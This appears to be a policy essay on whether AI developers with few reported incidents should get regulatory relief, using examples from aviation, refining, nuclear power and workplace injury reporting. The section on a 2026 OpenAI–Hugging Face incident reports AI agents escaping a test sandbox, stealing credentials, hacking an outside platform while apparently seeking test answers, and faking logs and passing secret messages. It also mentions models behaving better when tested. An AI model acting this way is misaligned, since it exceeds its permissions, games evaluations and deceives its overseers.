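### What a silent year means

Suppose a developer averages λ incidents a year and reports a share r of them. A regulator can then estimate only the product rλ from the record. If incidents arrive independently, the chance of a year with no reports is e^(−rλ). That chance is 37% both for a developer that averages one incident a year and reports every one, and for a developer that averages twenty and reports 5% of them. A longer record wouldn't distinguish the two, because both average one report a year.

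| True incidents a year | Share reported | Reports a year | Chance of a silent year | Chance of three silent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 61% | 22% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 82% | 55% |

A rule that gave relief after three years without a reported incident could favor developers that report few of their incidents. A developer that averaged twenty incidents a year and reported 1% of them would be eleven times as likely to get relief as one that averaged a single incident a year and reported every one.

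Silence can be evidence of concealment. Suppose every developer averages one incident a year, and half of developers report all their incidents while the other half report only 5%. If a developer reports nothing for three years, there is about a 95% chance that it is in the secretive half.

A regulator that knows r, the fraction of incidents a developer reports, can correct for underreporting. In the gamma-Poisson model, the estimated incident rate after n years and c reports becomes (α + c)/(β + rn), so each clean year counts as a fraction r of a year. For example, suppose a class of developers averages one incident a year, with α and β both equal to 1. Five clean years lower a developer's estimated rate to 0.17 incidents a year if it reports everything, but only to 0.8 if it reports 5% of incidents.

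r is hard to measure. One method is to compare the developer's reports with a list compiled by someone else, for example from victims and journalists. If outsiders find 20 incidents and the developer reported 5 of those, r is about 25%. If the developer filed 10 reports in all, it probably had about 40 incidents. This assumes that the developer is no more likely to report the incidents outsiders find than any others. It probably is more likely to, because it has little to gain from hiding what a victim has already announced. The method would then make the developer look more honest than it is.

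Changes in r, the share of incidents reported, also distort trends. If a developer cuts its incidents from ten a year to five and starts reporting half of them instead of a tenth, its reports rise from 1 a year to 2.5, so its record gets worse even though it has become safer and more honest.

### Injuries that employers don't record

Workers' compensation is a good place to look for this problem because many employers pay less when their workers claim less. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) used the two-list method in Michigan. They matched injuries in the federal government's annual survey, which relies on employers' own logs, with workers' compensation claims and other records for 1999 to 2001. The survey missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses on the combined lists, and as much as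 68% when the researchers allowed for cases on none of the lists.

Which employers leave injuries out matters even more for relief. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, studied 38 contractors and 1,390 of their workers at a large construction site in the United States. One insurance program covered the whole site, so they could compare its injury records with the logs each contractor kept for the federal safety regulator. They also surveyed workers about safety climate, meaning how seriously their company took safety. Contractors with a good safety climate left out 47% of the injuries they should have logged, and those with a poor one left out 81%.

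If two of these contractors each logged ten injuries, the one with the good safety climate would have had about 19 and the other about 53. Correcting both records by the same average reporting rate would still understate the more dangerous company's injuries.

Some pressure not to report comes from managers who want a clean record for its own sake. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) surveyed 98 workers at three industrial sites for *Under-reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace*. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% had lost time or needed restricted duties because of one. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisals. Managers described barriers to reporting that came from their goal of zero reported injuries.

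None of these three studies isolates the effect of insurance discounts. Workers also fail to report injuries because they think the injuries are minor or don't know the rules, and the logs at the construction site did not directly set premiums. Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) came closer in *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*, which used a survey of firms in Quebec. They found that experience rating led firms to put more effort into preventing injuries, but also into managing claims.

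Ontario's discounts became a scandal in 2008, when the Toronto Star reported that some of the rebates from the province's compensation board had gone to employers whose workers had died on the job. The board paid rebates to employers whose claims cost less than expected, and a large employer could have a death and still come in under its expected cost. If a worker had no dependants, a death could cost the board less in benefits than a long disability. The board later adopted a rule that could cancel an employer's rebate for a year with a fatal accident.

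That rule covered deaths, which are hard to hide, but not the injuries that employers could leave unreported. In *Funding Fairness* (2012), a review of the board's finances, the law professor Harry Arthurs wrote that some employers had almost certainly been suppressing claims. He called the board's failure to deal with this something of a "moral crisis".

### Making it cheaper to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how a regulator can get people to report their own violations without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the regulator catches one violator in ten. A violator who keeps quiet then expects to pay $1 million. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to anyone who comes forward, violators do better by reporting. The expected penalty is still about $1 million, so deterrence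 hardly changes, and the regulator no longer has to investigate the people who report.

Relief for a clean record raises the price of reporting instead. Let V be the value of the relief that a developer would lose by reporting an incident, S the fine for hiding one, and p the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden incident. Reporting costs V. Hiding costs p × (S + V) on average, because a developer that the regulator catches loses the relief as well. A developer that cares only about these costs will report if

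p > V/(S + V)

Suppose a developer has relief worth $50 million and would lose it if an incident came to light. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. With a single fine of that size, the developer would gain by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery was above 98%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine would be up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, so it could reach $365 million if the regulator discovered the incident after a year. With a fine that large, the developer would lose by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery was above 12%. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation would further discourage hiding, and many people would report out of conscience. But a regulator could avoid the problem by withdrawing relief only from developers that hide incidents. Developers that reported honestly would then keep their relief, and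 any chance of discovery would favor reporting.

The best-known scheme of this type is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can escape a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the pilot must not have had an FAA violation in the past five years. NASA removes names from the reports before it shares them.

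NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, which NASA uses to warn airlines and regulators about hazards. But NASA cautions against using them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. A regulator also couldn't use them to rate an individual pilot or airline, because NASA removes the names. Pilots report freely partly because the reports can't count against them, but a regulatory relief scheme for AI developers would need reports that can count against the developer.

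The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps the names of companies that report their own violations. Under its 1995 audit policy, a company that discloses a violation within 21 days of finding it, and then fixes it, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The EPA waives the punitive part in full only if the company found the violation through an audit or a similar system, and otherwise cuts it by 75%. This condition is useful because a duty to report known violations can discourage companies from looking for them. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

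Critics can fairly object that most violations disclosed under the policy were minor, such as missing paperwork, as Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. Companies also rarely disclose violations just because the offer exists. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory would predict.

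In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that the relief was justified. This is good evidence for a kind of regulatory relief, but the companies earned it by admitting violations and promising to police themselves, so their records were not clean.

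### What AI developers have to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules on reporting AI incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would add federal ones.

| Rule | Does theft of weights or loss of control count if nobody gets hurt? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Closely follows California | The state | 72 hours |
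| Illinois, from January 2027 | No | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Theft of weights does | EU AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes | Commerce Department | 72 hours |

California's law, SB 53, shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules. New York's law originally differed, but an amendment signed in March brought it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to meet a binding duty under the EU's AI Act.

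The definitions matter more for a safety record than the deadlines do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as worded before the governor signed it, has the same four categories of critical safety incident as the FRONTIER Act. But like California's law, it counts theft of weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

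A developer does not currently have to report the theft of even the most dangerous model's weights as such until someone is hurt. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a report whether or not anyone was hurt. But the bill does not define loss of control, so developers and regulators could still disagree about which escapes count.

Under both the bill and the Illinois act, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates slowly therefore gets more time. The bill also lets the Commerce Department order an extra outside assessment after an incident, so reporting can bring more scrutiny even if no relief is at stake.

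### How a hack stayed off the record

The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows how a narrow definition can keep a safety record clean. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

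The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception category comes closest to applying. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Later in August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator might reasonably see that as deceiving the developer to get around monitoring, but would still have to decide whether the behavior showed a materially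 higher risk of catastrophe.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an emergency agency, which could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that need no response. It becomes a problem if a regulator later treats the absence of reports as a clean safety record.

The share of incidents that enter the record, r, is the product of the shares that pass each stage of reporting. Suppose a developer notices 80% of its incidents, 5% of those meet the legal definition, and it reports 90% of those that do. Then r is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 3.6%. With twenty incidents a year, this developer has a 49% chance of a year with no reports, although it obeys the law nine times out of ten. If the legislature widened the definition to cover half of the noticed incidents, a year with no reports would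 become almost impossible, and the developer would have ten times as many reports without being any less safe.

Incidents may also become harder to notice. Some models can recognize when they are being tested and may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. A developer's evaluation results could then make a model look safer than it is.

California may soon widen its definition. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, the state recommended expanding incident reporting and mentioned dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also urges California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

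In August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would expand safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This counts against the idea that developers always prefer narrow rules. But no developer currently gets relief for having few reports. If $50 million a year depended on the definition of an incident, companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a narrow definition.

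### What the public has learned so far

Very little of what the public knows about AI incidents came from mandatory reports. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed breakouts of their own, and none of these cases triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

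In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that Meta, Google DeepMind and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. Meta soon confirmed this by disclosing one of its own. Until then, a regulator comparing public records would have rated Meta above the two companies that had disclosed their failures.

It is also hard to tell whether developers have filed the reports the law does require. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Developers send their reports to the state, which does not have to publish them individually. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers also send the state summaries, every three months or on another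 schedule, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential too.

California's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027. Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first, and exempts the incident reports themselves from its freedom of information law. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress and the president from 2028. All three call for anonymous, aggregated information. That protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be candid, but insurers could not use it to set a premium for a particular developer, and researchers could not use it to check whether a regulator's decision to grant relief made sense.

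A company can have no reported incidents and still leave outsiders unsure whether it has followed its own rules. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The federal government could provide an independent check, but it has been publishing less. It now reviews some models before release under a framework the White House intends to keep secret. De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) writes that the administration also reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy concedes some technical findings should stay classified, but wants the government to publish yearly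 statistics on how many models it reviewed and what the results were.

### Employees and outside investigators

Employees can reveal incidents that a company would prefer to hide. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who came across a leak while working on something else might not be protected. New York's law has no comparable protection. Members of the public can report incidents to California and Illinois, and could do so under the FRONTIER Act, but they will rarely know about an escape inside a company's network.

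In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, linked them to the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Associated Press reported the two sides' differing accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News.

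OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what they had done. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the hack. Korbak also said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

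The public evidence does not settle who is right. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, including some that would be dangerous if leaked, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail. But the three researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees don't know exactly what they can say without being fired and may decide to tell investigators less.

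Outside investigators also depend on the company for access. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular behavior in May. They agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. The FRONTIER Act would give the licensed bodies that assess the largest developers a right to the records and staff they need, and would require those bodies to describe any material limits on their access.

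Anthropic has also given METR access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check much of the disagreement themselves.

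An understatement can be unintentional, and Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. On 10 November the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

METR could correct Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic had let it see the data, and it could describe the faked logs only because OpenAI had chosen to give it access. A developer that gave outsiders no access would have had neither finding on its record.

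## Near misses as a more informative record

Incident reports matter because incidents happen far more often than catastrophes. An advocate of relief can accept that there will never be enough AI catastrophes to rate a developer by, and propose counting precursors instead. A precursor is a more frequent, less harmful event on the causal path to a catastrophe, such as an airliner losing one of its two engines.

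A clean record can be much more informative under this proposal. Suppose developers average five precursors over some period, and their true rates differ as much as in the earlier example with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. The gamma-Poisson formula gives a developer with no precursors an estimated precursor rate five-sixths below the average. If a fixed fraction of precursors turn into catastrophes, its estimated risk of catastrophe also falls by five-sixths, compared with less than a twentieth after five years without a catastrophe in the earlier example.

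The result depends on whether the regulator counts the right precursor. If only 40% of the risk comes from catastrophes preceded by that event, the same clean record lowers the estimated total risk by a third. If the developer's precursors are also three times as likely as the average developer's to end in catastrophe, the record lowers the estimate by only a fifth.

### Four conditions

A precursor has to meet four conditions before a regulator can safely base relief on it:

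1. **It lies on the causal path.** Preventing the event has to prevent some catastrophes, and the regulator needs at least a rough idea of how many.
2. **It is common enough to measure.** A safe developer and a dangerous one should have visibly different counts within a few years.
3. **Someone independent observes it.** Otherwise the count partly measures a developer's willingness to report.
4. **It is hard to improve without improving safety.** A developer should not be able to lower the count by changing a definition, looking less carefully or moving the danger elsewhere.

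### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

Aviation's ETOPS scheme (now short for "extended operations") comes close to meeting all four. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine can fly on the other, but over an ocean it may have to do so for hours. From 1953, American rules kept these airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at one-engine speed. As jet engines improved, the FAA allowed longer diversions under ETOPS. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

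The precursor is an engine shutdown in flight. To qualify through service experience, an airplane-engine combination normally needs 250,000 engine-hours across all the airlines that fly it, and a shutdown rate below a limit that is stricter for longer permitted diversions. The limits in the table below are from the FAA's *Appendix K*. The last column is a simplified calculation for an eight-hour flight, assuming that engines fail independently and that every shutdown leads to a diversion of the maximum length.

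| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that both engines stop on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

In the middle row, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down in eight hours is 0.032%. The other engine then has a 0.006% chance of stopping during the three-hour diversion. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 52 million chance of losing both engines. This risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

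Nobody could have shown this by waiting for crashes. By the rule of three, showing a risk of 1 in 52 million would take 156 million flights without a double failure. Boeing's twins made just over 7 million ETOPS flights between 1985 and 2011, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011). The required 250,000 engine-hours amount to fewer than 16,000 eight-hour twin-engine flights, which would include about five engine shutdowns at the highest rate allowed for 180-minute approval.

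Five shutdowns is still a small number, and a combination with twice the permitted rate would have about a 7% chance of recording five or fewer. The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the rate alone. The manufacturer has to list every shutdown, find its cause where possible, and show that a fix works. Each airline also needs its own experience, normally 12 months with the airplane before it can fly 120-minute routes and another 12 months at that level before it can fly 180-minute ones.

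Engine shutdowns are hard to hide because pilots, mechanics, the airline and the manufacturer all know about them. Airlines have to report each one to the FAA within 96 hours. A pilot could keep a shutdown off the record by leaving a failing engine running, but manufacturers also have to list flameouts and losses of thrust control, even if nobody shut the engine down. When the FAA was drafting its 2007 rule, many airlines and manufacturers asked it to count fewer events or reduce the consequences of a high rate. AI developers would probably do the same if regulatory relief depended on a similar count.

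### How airlines and airplanes lose their permission

An airline must investigate if its own engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds 0.05, 0.03 or 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on how far from an airport it flies. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) requires it to submit its findings within 30 days. If the cause is a systematic fault in the airline's maintenance or operations, the FAA can shorten the airline's permitted diversion time. The FAA can also revoke its approval for extended operations, but says it will never do so because of a high rate alone.

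Small fleets are the reason for this caution. In the FAA's example, ten airplanes that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown raises the fleet's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit for the longest flights, and keeps it above the limit for a year. Even if the fleet's true rate were exactly 0.01, it would have at least one shutdown in about half of all years. A fleet of 100 airplanes flying the same hours could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit.

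The FAA has also withdrawn permission because the engines might not fail independently. In 2018 it learned that blades in some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 could vibrate and crack at high thrust. When one engine stops, pilots normally run the other at high thrust until they land, so an ETOPS diversion could make the remaining engine fail too. The FAA cut the limit for the affected airplanes from 330 minutes to 140, as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported. A second order, in the Federal Register (2018), banned ETOPS flights for some versions of the engine. The FAA skipped public comment because of the danger.

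The shutdown rate alone could not have revealed this danger, because it measures how often engines stop, not how likely the other engine is to stop after the first. The FAA knew about the danger because the companies had investigated the failures and told it the cause.

The shutdown rate also covers only one way of losing both engines. In August 2001 a twin-engine airliner landed on an island in the eastern Atlantic with neither engine running, because its crew had not realized that fuel was leaking. Everyone aboard could have died, and a low shutdown rate would not have ruled this out. By 2000, engine shutdowns accounted for less than 10% of diversions by Boeing's ETOPS twins, according to the company's data. The FAA therefore has separate requirements for dangers such as cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure, and its 2007 rule added a low-fuel warning.

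### An airplane with no record

Boeing wanted permission for 180-minute flights with its new 777 from the first day of service, when the airplane would have no service record. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency agreed to accept five other kinds of evidence together:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, instead of only making sure that the airplane could survive one.
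- It had to remove the causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier airplanes.
- It had to test those fixes and any new technology, with 3,000 simulated flights on an engine and 1,000 on a complete airplane.
- Failures during the tests had to be no more frequent or serious than on airplanes that already had 180-minute approval.
- It had to track every relevant problem and prove a fix before approval, and keep reporting problems afterwards.

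The FAA chose 3,000 flights because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS airplanes had appeared by then. Two commenters objected. One proposed approving 120 minutes at first, and 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology or 50,000 for new technology. Norris reported for Flightglobal that European regulators also planned to grant no more than 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours before allowing 180 for the version with General Electric engines.

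The FAA's decision worked out well. By January 2000, more than 200 of the airplanes had accumulated over two million engine-hours, with 0.007 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, about a third of the permitted rate, according to the FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000).

This is a good precedent for a developer that wants relief for a new model. But the tests could replace service experience only because the FAA had years of data on how earlier engines failed and how long their faults took to appear. Nobody can yet say how many test runs would reveal 99% of the dangerous faults in a frontier model.

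### Good injury rates before explosions

Oil companies have judged safety by the wrong events. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had been measuring safety mainly by injuries to individual workers. Its website, quoted in the blog post *BP Kills More Than Any Other Refining* (2005), reported a company-wide rate of 0.08 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked in 2004. That is less than one such injury a year for every thousand full-time workers, and better than BP's target.

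Most such injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Preventing them does little to stop a tower from overflowing with flammable liquid, as one did at Texas City. Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases "process safety", as distinct from the personal safety that injury rates measure. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that BP's managers had paid attention to and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety, as *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019) recounts. The CSB also found that the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news.

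Better warning signs were available. The refinery's database recorded 399 leaks and other releases in 2002 and 607 in 2004. The unit that exploded had a long history of releases and fires, according to a CSB (2025) digest. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) also describes earlier overfilling of towers, a 2002 study that warned of a major incident, and a list of key risks for 2005 that included "Texas City kills someone". ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reported that the refinery had had 23 deaths in the previous 30 years, so even its personal safety record looked good only by some measures.

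The injury rate misled the regulator as well. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concentrated its inspections on workplaces with many injuries. It had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. This targeting was in effect regulatory relief for a good record, and it directed inspectors away from refineries because their injury rates were low.

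The industry kept citing injury rates after the Texas City explosion. A union survey of 51 refineries found that 90% had at least one hazardous condition like those at Texas City. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, Ron Chittim of the American Petroleum Institute disputed that the problem was industry-wide, pointing out that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing. Both sets of figures could be right, because they measure different dangers.

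The same thing happened at sea on 20 April 2010, when gas from a BP well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, as measured by its injury statistics.

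A more useful record would have covered "kicks", which are unexpected flows of oil or gas into a well that become blowouts if crews don't control them. In March 2010, the Deepwater Horizon's crew took about half an hour to notice a kick in the same well. A few months earlier, a kick on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had nearly become a blowout, but the lessons did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The frequency of kicks and the time crews took to notice them would have been much better evidence about the next blowout than the injury rate.

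### Nuclear indicators and the inspections that remain

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has linked oversight to a record more systematically. Since 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has rated each plant green, white, yellow or red on a set of performance indicators. For example, the indicator for unplanned reactor shutdowns turns white when a plant has more than three per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors' findings get a color too. A plant with all green ratings receives only baseline inspections. Worse colors bring more inspections, then demands for corrective action and eventually a shutdown order.

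Every plant gets the baseline inspection program, however good its record. Inspectors use it to check areas that no indicator covers and to verify the data plants report. The NRC also stations resident inspectors at each site.

Even with this minimum, the NRC missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the indicators had all been green. In March 2002, workers found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a stainless-steel liner about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

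One indicator did measure leaks of reactor coolant, but this leak was well under the limit of one gallon a minute, and even a small leak can do severe damage if it drips on the same steel for years. Other signs were visible inside the plant. Rust and boric acid clogged air filters so fast that workers had to change them every day or two, and photographs from April 2000 showed reddish deposits on the lid. The operator, FirstEnergy, later accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

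Davis-Besse shows why a minimum level of inspection is needed and that it can fail. Inspectors had access to the plant but did not follow up on the warning signs. If the NRC had cut inspections further because the indicators were green, it would have had even less chance of noticing the problem.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and focus on credible risks, as part of an overhaul of the agency's rules due by November 2026. Some burdens probably are unnecessary after a quarter of a century in which American plants have had no core meltdown. But more green indicators don't weaken the argument for the baseline program, which is that a dangerous plant can have green indicators.

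### Putting a probability on a near miss

Treating all precursors alike has another weakness, which is that some come much closer to disaster than others. Since 1979 the NRC has dealt with this through accident precursor analysis. Analysts take an actual event at a plant and work out how likely it was to end in damage to the reactor core:

1. They start with a computer model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core and a probability for each failure.
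2. They change the model to match the event. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, and weakened equipment gets a higher probability than usual.
3. They recalculate the probability of core damage. If the event has already happened, the result is a conditional probability. If the plant was running with a hidden weakness, they calculate how much the weakness added to the risk while it lasted.

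The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand.

Analysts estimated that the faults at Davis-Besse added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage in the year before the plant shut down in February 2002. They counted the corroded lid and cracked nozzles, along with two faults that workers found later. Debris from a burst lid could have blocked the drain that supplies emergency cooling water, and some emergency pumps might have failed. A 20% chance that the lid or a nozzle would burst during the year, followed by a 3% chance that emergency cooling would fail, would give the same probability.

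By this measure, Davis-Besse was as serious as 6,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold. A regulator that only counted precursors could have rated a plant with three trivial events as worse.

Analysts can also add up these probabilities to estimate how often disasters should happen. In 1982, Minarick and Kukielka at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the first such estimate. They screened about 19,400 event reports from American reactors between 1969 and 1979 and found 169 precursors. The total implied a rate of one case of severe core damage in roughly every 220 to 590 years of reactor operation. The industry argued that this rate was much too high, partly because the models left out ways operators could have recovered. Only one such accident happened in the period, at Three Mile Island, which was too few to show who was right.

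Precursor analysis makes a record much more informative, but a lot of the information comes from the risk model. Engineers know what a reactor's pumps and valves do and have tested how often they fail, but their estimates can still be wrong by a large factor.

### The dispute over the accident pyramid

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance employee. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this as a pyramid, and many have concluded that preventing less serious accidents will prevent a proportional number of serious ones.

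Critics reply that the ratio is only an average over accidents with different causes. Their best example is Texas City, because fewer falls would not have prevented the explosion. Another is airlines, where Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American carriers with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

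Good evidence also supports the pyramid. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more non-fatal injuries were more likely to have a death later. Many deaths in mines come from the same machines, vehicles and falling rock that cause lesser injuries, so this result fits the critics' explanation too. A small accident is useful evidence about a large one if both have the same cause and luck mainly determines how severe the outcome is.

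For AI, counting offensive answers, data leaks and escapes from test environments together would repeat BP's mistake. Offensive answers would dominate the total because they are common, and they are also easy to reduce.

### What AI developers could count

The table applies the four conditions to the most plausible candidates.

| Candidate | On a path to catastrophe? | Common enough? | Seen by someone independent? | Hard to improve without getting safer? |
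|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failures that outsiders find | Yes, for misuse | Yes | Yes, if the regulator picks the testers | Only if the effort and the targets stay the same |
| Security breaches | Yes, for theft of weights | Minor ones only | Rarely | No, because weaker monitoring finds fewer |
| Misuse that got through | Yes | Probably | Sometimes, by victims | No, for the same reason |
| Improper actions by agents in use | Yes, for loss of control | Yes | When they affect outsiders | Only if every developer logs them the same way |

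Safeguard failures are the best candidate for a near-miss record. Testers look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer a range of harmful requests. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The time experts need is a useful measure because it can distinguish two developers whose systems both eventually fail.

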